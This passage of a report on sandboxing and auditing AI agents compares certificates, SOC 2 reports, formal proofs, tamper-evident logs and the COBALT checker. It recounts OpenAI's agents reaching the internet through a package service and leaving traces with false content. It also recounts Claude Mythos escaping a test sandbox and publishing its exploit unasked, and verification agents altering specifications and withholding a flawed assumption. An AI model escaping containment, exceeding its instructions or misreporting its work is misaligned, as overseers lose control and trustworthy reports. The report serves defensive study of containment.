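BSI's EAL4+ certificate also includes the Advanced Audit package, which concerns the operating system's event records. The certificate therefore relates to both meanings of audit, because an outside laboratory examined the system's record-keeping as well as its isolation. But this doesn't mean that an AI agent on the system has a tamper-evident audit trail.

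A developer who runs Firecracker on SP4 would get only part of this assurance. The certificate applies to KVM as SUSE ships and configures it, not to Firecracker or to KVM on another company's servers. It can't guarantee that SUSE's kernel is free of flaws. The Linux flaw that Tencent found in 2026 was about nine years old, so SP4 may well have contained it while the laboratory was evaluating the system.

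The laboratory that evaluated IBM's PR/SM examined it more deeply and considered highly skilled attackers. IBM's mainframes can run Linux, so an agent could use ordinary tools inside a partition. However, few developers have a mainframe, and some Python packages may lack a version for its processors.

### SOC 2 reports and penetration tests

Companies that rent out computing services, including sandboxes, commonly offer customers a SOC 2 report instead of a Common Criteria certificate. An independent accounting firm examines the company's procedures for security and, if the company chooses, for other matters such as availability and privacy. A type 1 report covers whether those procedures were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the company followed them over a period, often six to twelve months.

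For example, the auditor might check that the company cancelled the accounts of a sample of former employees, or that somebody reviewed a sample of software changes. These checks give some evidence about how people run a sandbox service. The auditor does not normally try to escape from a microVM or test whether its monitor handles malformed requests correctly.

In a penetration test, the company hires specialists to attack its systems for an agreed time. This comes closer to examining the isolation if the sandbox is in scope. The testers report the flaws they find, but they don't have to show that the sandbox provides a stated set of guarantees, and customers may see only a summary. A clean report could come from a two-week test that covered a website and its login system but not the virtual machines.

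One advantage of these substitutes over a product certificate is that they can cover how a company operates its service. A Common Criteria evaluation of OpenAI's container software alone would have missed the shared login and the slow patching that helped its agents. A SOC 2 auditor might have noticed either problem if the research network had been in scope, but probably not the new flaws in Artifactory.

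There is little public evidence of either kind for agents, and most products in the AI Agent Index had none. A customer who wants to know whether a sandbox will contain an agent should ask which version the assessors examined, whether they tried to break out of it, and whether the assessment covered the network filter and shared folders.

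## Why full audit is rare

None of the systems covered so far combines a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions with an assurance evaluation of everything that confines the agent. Possible reasons are cost, the pace of change, failures outside the examined part, weak demand, and that strict confinement makes agents less useful. Some of these reasons apply more to one kind of audit than the other. Proofs have been expensive, for example, but tamper-evident logs are cheap.

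### The systems compared

| System | Boundary | Trusted computing base | Evidence that it holds | Record of actions | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex shell sandboxes | Kernel rules on files and network | Host's kernel, rule lists, proxy, programs that use project files | Attacks by researchers and contestants | The framework's own log | Contestants broke both products in 2026 |
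| Docker container | The kernel's separate view of files and network | Host's kernel, container software, settings | Small escape tests | Host monitoring can see its processes | Models escaped from containers with planted weaknesses |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The Sentry and the host's kernel | Wide use and one small escape test | Optional monitoring feature | Compatibility bugs, but no escape in these cases |
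| Vercel's microVMs | Separate kernel | Virtual machine monitor, processor, network filter | Bounty contest | Hard to reconstruct from the host | An approved server could pass data to an unapproved one |
| Claude Cowork on a Mac | Virtual machine | Hypervisor, file sharing, guest's kernel | Long use of the hypervisor | Event logs that administrators can export | Root in the guest could reach files outside the chosen folder |
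| Terrarium (WebAssembly) | A runtime that offers only chosen functions | Runtime and host functions | The runtime's design | Depends on the surrounding program | A flaw let code run on the host as root |
| seL4 | Microkernel with capabilities | Hardware, start-up code, devices | Public machine-checked proofs for some versions | A ledger in Alhindi's agent system | Flaws in code the proofs don't cover |
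| Nitro Isolation Engine | Virtual machines behind a small verified component | Hardware, compiler, unverified parts | Machine-checked proof that outsiders can't yet check | None of the agent's actions | None reported |
| SUSE Linux with KVM | User accounts and virtual machines | Linux, including KVM | EAL4+ certificate | Operating-system events | May have contained a nine-year-old Linux flaw during evaluation |
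| OpenAI's research sandboxes | Container in a virtual machine, behind network controls | All of these, plus the package service | Outside review after the breach, mostly of the agents' behaviour | Detailed traces, some with false content | Agents reached the internet through the package service |

Two of these come fairly close to a full audit. Alhindi's agent system on seL4 has an append-only ledger, but it ran on a version of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. SUSE's certificate covers isolation and event records, but an operating system's events don't show why an agent acted or who asked it to. Dai and colleagues' ledger is tamper-evident, but it came without an assurance evaluation of the sandbox.

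### Cost and expertise

Proofs used to take far more work than most software projects could manage. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate that verifying seL4 took roughly twenty person-years, compared with two to build it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the fact that people had to write the proofs by hand. The newsletter article *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that many programming languages lack the necessary tools and that users may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

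AI has weakened this explanation. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of verification, since a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and a model can try again. In April 2026, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI-assisted methods as far from ready for large verification projects. By October, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had used Claude Code to verify the xv6 teaching kernel, which is about three quarters as large as seL4 was in 2009.

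| | seL4 in 2009 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | About 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Effort | 11 person-years, or about 20 with reusable tools | Two people over 102 days |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Must the compiler be correct? | Yes | No |

The two researchers spent little more than half a person-year, even if both worked every day. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud machines. The subscriptions had a flat price, and the agents processed 174 billion input tokens, so paying by the token would probably have cost much more.

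The saving in expertise is smaller. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are operating-systems researchers at MIT, and they built on tools that did not exist in 2009. They designed the overall approach themselves and gave the agents about 160,000 words of instructions. Early on, agents sometimes changed what a function was supposed to do to make the proof easier.

A proof checker can't catch that kind of mistake. Near the end of the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about recovery from power failures was useless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The proof was valid, and the checker had accepted it. An agent had recorded the assumption in a long design document but did not point it out until the researchers asked whether the work was finished.

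An assessor therefore still has to read the statement that was proved. For xv6's main theorem, this means reading about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. That is far less than 1.6 million lines, but few people can do it well.

Overhead was a good explanation for the lack of proofs until about 2026, but it has never been a good explanation for why tamper-evident logs are rare. Aegis added only about 8 milliseconds to each tool call, yet Wei found tamper-evident trails in very few projects. Running a separate recorder, protecting private data and reading the records take some resources, but a small team can build the log itself.

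### The pace of change

A certification laboratory can take a year to examine a product, while Anthropic releases a new version of Claude Code every few days. Proofs about machine code are even easier to invalidate than certificates, because recompiling a program can move its instructions and invalidate every proof that refers to their addresses.

AI also helps update proofs when the code changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs for 26 new versions of xv6 and could measure the work for 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the kernel had gained a new check and the specification had to change with it. Rebuilding and checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

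At that speed, a developer could re-prove a small component for every release. Verifying a whole agent framework would be harder because it is much larger and somebody would first have to specify what it should do. Certification also remains slow, since its value depends on outsiders doing the work.

The pace of change explains fairly well why frameworks like Claude Code have no certificate. It explains less well why slower-changing parts, such as the isolation boundary underneath, haven't been evaluated. It hardly affects logs, because a hash chain works the same way whatever version of the framework writes the entries. But an update could add a tool that acts by a route the recorder doesn't cover, so someone needs to check updates for this.

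### Failures outside the examined part

Evaluating the hypervisor or the microVM alone would not have revealed the failures in Claude Cowork and at Vercel and OpenAI. Even a verified program runs on other software that may be unverified. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean, and found a memory error in Lean's runtime.

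A proof can also cover too little of the program itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, avoided the need to write specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness is a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues describe the process:

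1. The library and its harness are compiled into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software generates the statement that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the new version.

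The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, but each proof applies only to the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program tries to read 40 bytes twice. After the first read, only 24 bytes remain. The library checks the second read against the total of 64 instead of the remaining 24, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so it never crashes, and the proof is correct even though the library has a serious bug.

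One reply is that failures may occur outside the examined parts because the examination works. seL4's known flaws, for example, are in code that the proofs don't cover. On this view, people should examine more of the system rather than give up on examination.

Researchers have started to build harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and Lim and colleagues have published them for 29 libraries. Proving a library correct is harder because the proof has to cover sequences of any length, and the researchers offer these proofs as open challenges. The xv6 theorem covers a simple sandbox as well as the kernel. It guarantees that an unverified program in this sandbox can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it, but it doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another.

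This explanation is strong, but it mainly concerns how much an evaluation is worth. A company has less reason to pay for a proof of its hypervisor if its own file sharing is more likely to fail. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to audit trails, because a recorder at the edge of the network could log what passed through the package service even if nobody had evaluated that service.

### Weak demand

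Few official documents require or recommend either kind of audit. The EU AI Act's logging duties have been postponed and don't require logs to be tamper-evident, and the NCSC's advice on agents is not binding.

SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, is more specific, although it predates these agents. Of its three baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, only the last includes cryptographic protection of logs. The catalogue also lists formal specifications with supporting proofs, but no baseline includes them. An agency can therefore follow the standard baseline for most of its systems without doing either half of a full audit.

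Podala Narasimha's framework aligns a list of threats to agents on Kubernetes with the top ten risks for agents published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance. One of these threats is that nobody can trace an action to the person who requested it, the prompt and the approval. The framework would address this by linking every request, model call, tool call and approval in a single trace. This would make an investigation much easier, but it would not by itself prevent someone from editing the trace later. The framework also comes without measurements of how well it stops attacks.

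There is little public evidence on what insurers ask for. Buyers of agents can't easily compare what vendors offer, because most products in the AI Agent Index have no documented third-party testing. If buyers can't tell a well-examined sandbox from a poorly examined one, a vendor gains little by paying for a thorough examination.

But some companies invest without being legally required to. AWS verified much of its isolation engine, and Vercel offered up to $1 million to people who could break its sandbox. Both sell computing services to customers who share hardware, so an isolation failure would threaten their main business. The maker of a coding agent that runs on the user's own laptop has less at stake, since the user bears much of the damage.

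Makers of smart-card chips routinely get level 6 certificates, presumably because banks and governments insist on them, which suggests that demand matters a lot. Weak demand probably best explains the lack of tamper-evident logs, which developers could add cheaply if customers asked. It also helps explain the lack of evaluations, but demand alone would not have made proofs affordable before AI could write them.

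### Strict confinement and usefulness

Users often find that a strict sandbox interferes with their work. Most former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey stopped using them for that reason, and the agent failed more than half of its ordinary tasks under the strictest version of KAIROS.

This explains weak isolation better than it explains the lack of audit. An outside recorder doesn't take away any of the agent's abilities, and assessors can evaluate a permissive sandbox as long as its makers state clearly what it permits. Narrow rules can also avoid some of the trade-off. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes rule that lets an agent change how many copies of a service run but blocks the most dangerous setting, which is zero.

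Usefulness does affect evaluations indirectly. A certificate or proof applies to particular settings, and users change settings when something doesn't work. If a developer shares Docker's control socket or lets a failed command run outside the sandbox, an evaluation of the original configuration is a poor guide to what the agent can now do. A vendor may reasonably doubt that an expensive evaluation would still apply on most customers' machines.

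### The case for doing more now

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in the software that sandboxes depend on. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software, but people had time to review only about 6,000.

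Many of these reports probably describe real flaws. In an earlier update on the same effort, Anthropic said that reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws that a model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as high or critical. The rest of the 29,000 include less serious candidates, so the same rates may not hold for the full set.

Repairs are slower still. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12 percent. Some reports were probably recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, attackers with similar models could find many of the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

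Anthropic concludes that the usual defences are no longer enough and that developers need ways to prove that code has no bugs. It sells the models that would write those proofs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Zeldovich worked on both Anthropic's project and the xv6 proof, so they are not fully independent evidence. But Rocq checked the proofs in both projects, and anyone can download the xv6 proof and check it again.

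The argument for proofs is strongest for small components that many sandboxes share. Patching one flaw in Linux leaves an unknown number of others, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in the part it covers. A large, unproven kernel therefore becomes a riskier boundary as attackers' tools improve. Proofs won't fix a shared login or an overly broad network rule, and companies may get more protection at first from correcting those. Tamper-evident logs also become more useful if break-ins are more likely, and developers can add them without waiting for better proof tools.

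### Automated checks for arithmetic flaws

Developers can check a sandbox for specific flaws without fully verifying it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox during a test in which it was asked to try. The model then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. In response, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presents COBALT, a tool that checks sandbox code for certain arithmetic flaws before an agent runs in it.

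COBALT looks for three main kinds of flaw in C or C++ programs. In an overflow, a number becomes too large for the space that holds it and wraps around to a small one. In an underflow, a subtraction goes below zero and wraps around to a large number. In the third kind, a program converts a number to a type that can't represent it correctly.

Suppose a program reserves memory for n records of 16 bytes each and stores the total in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If n is 268,435,456, the total should be 4,294,967,296, but it wraps around to zero. The program then reserves no memory and writes the records over other data.

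COBALT translates such a calculation into a formula and gives it to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Any values Z3 finds show how the overflow could happen. If Z3 proves that none exist, the overflow can't happen within the limits of the formula. For example, Z3 proves the calculation safe if n must be below 268,435,456. The process is automatic, and each search stops after at most 60 seconds.

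The evidence comes from four open-source projects, none of them an AI sandbox. Developers of the encryption library wolfSSL merged a fix, though nobody confirmed that the flaw affected security. The maintainers of Mosquitto, a messaging program, acknowledged another report. Blain sent the remaining findings to NASA but does not describe a response.

In one of the checks, Blain tries to show that the wolfSSL fix works by using Z3 to test whether a 32-bit number can exceed 4,294,967,295. No 32-bit number can, so Z3 would return the same result whatever the code did. The fix may be good, but this check gives no evidence for it. As with the first xv6 theorem about power failures, somebody has to read the statement to see whether it means anything.

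COBALT also works on simplified pieces of code, so it may report a flaw that a check elsewhere in the program makes impossible to trigger. Blain does not know how often the tool raises such false alarms on large projects. It does not look for many other serious flaws, such as a program using memory it has already released. It works only on C and C++, which excludes gVisor and the Nitro engine, but it could still be useful for Linux and other older code underneath many sandboxes.

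Blain argues that COBALT could have found the flaw Mythos used, but only if that flaw was arithmetic, in C or C++, and of a kind the tool covers. Anthropic has not published the details, and Blain has not seen the sandbox's code, so this is speculation. Blain also proposes an append-only log, a filter on the agent's output, and rules that check its actions. Those parts exist as software, but they have not been fully tested as a complete containment system.

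The approach takes few resources and is worth using as a first pass over C code. It could supply part of an assurance evaluation, but most of the work would remain. COBALT would not have flagged the shared login or the permitted package service that OpenAI's agents used, because neither was an arithmetic error.
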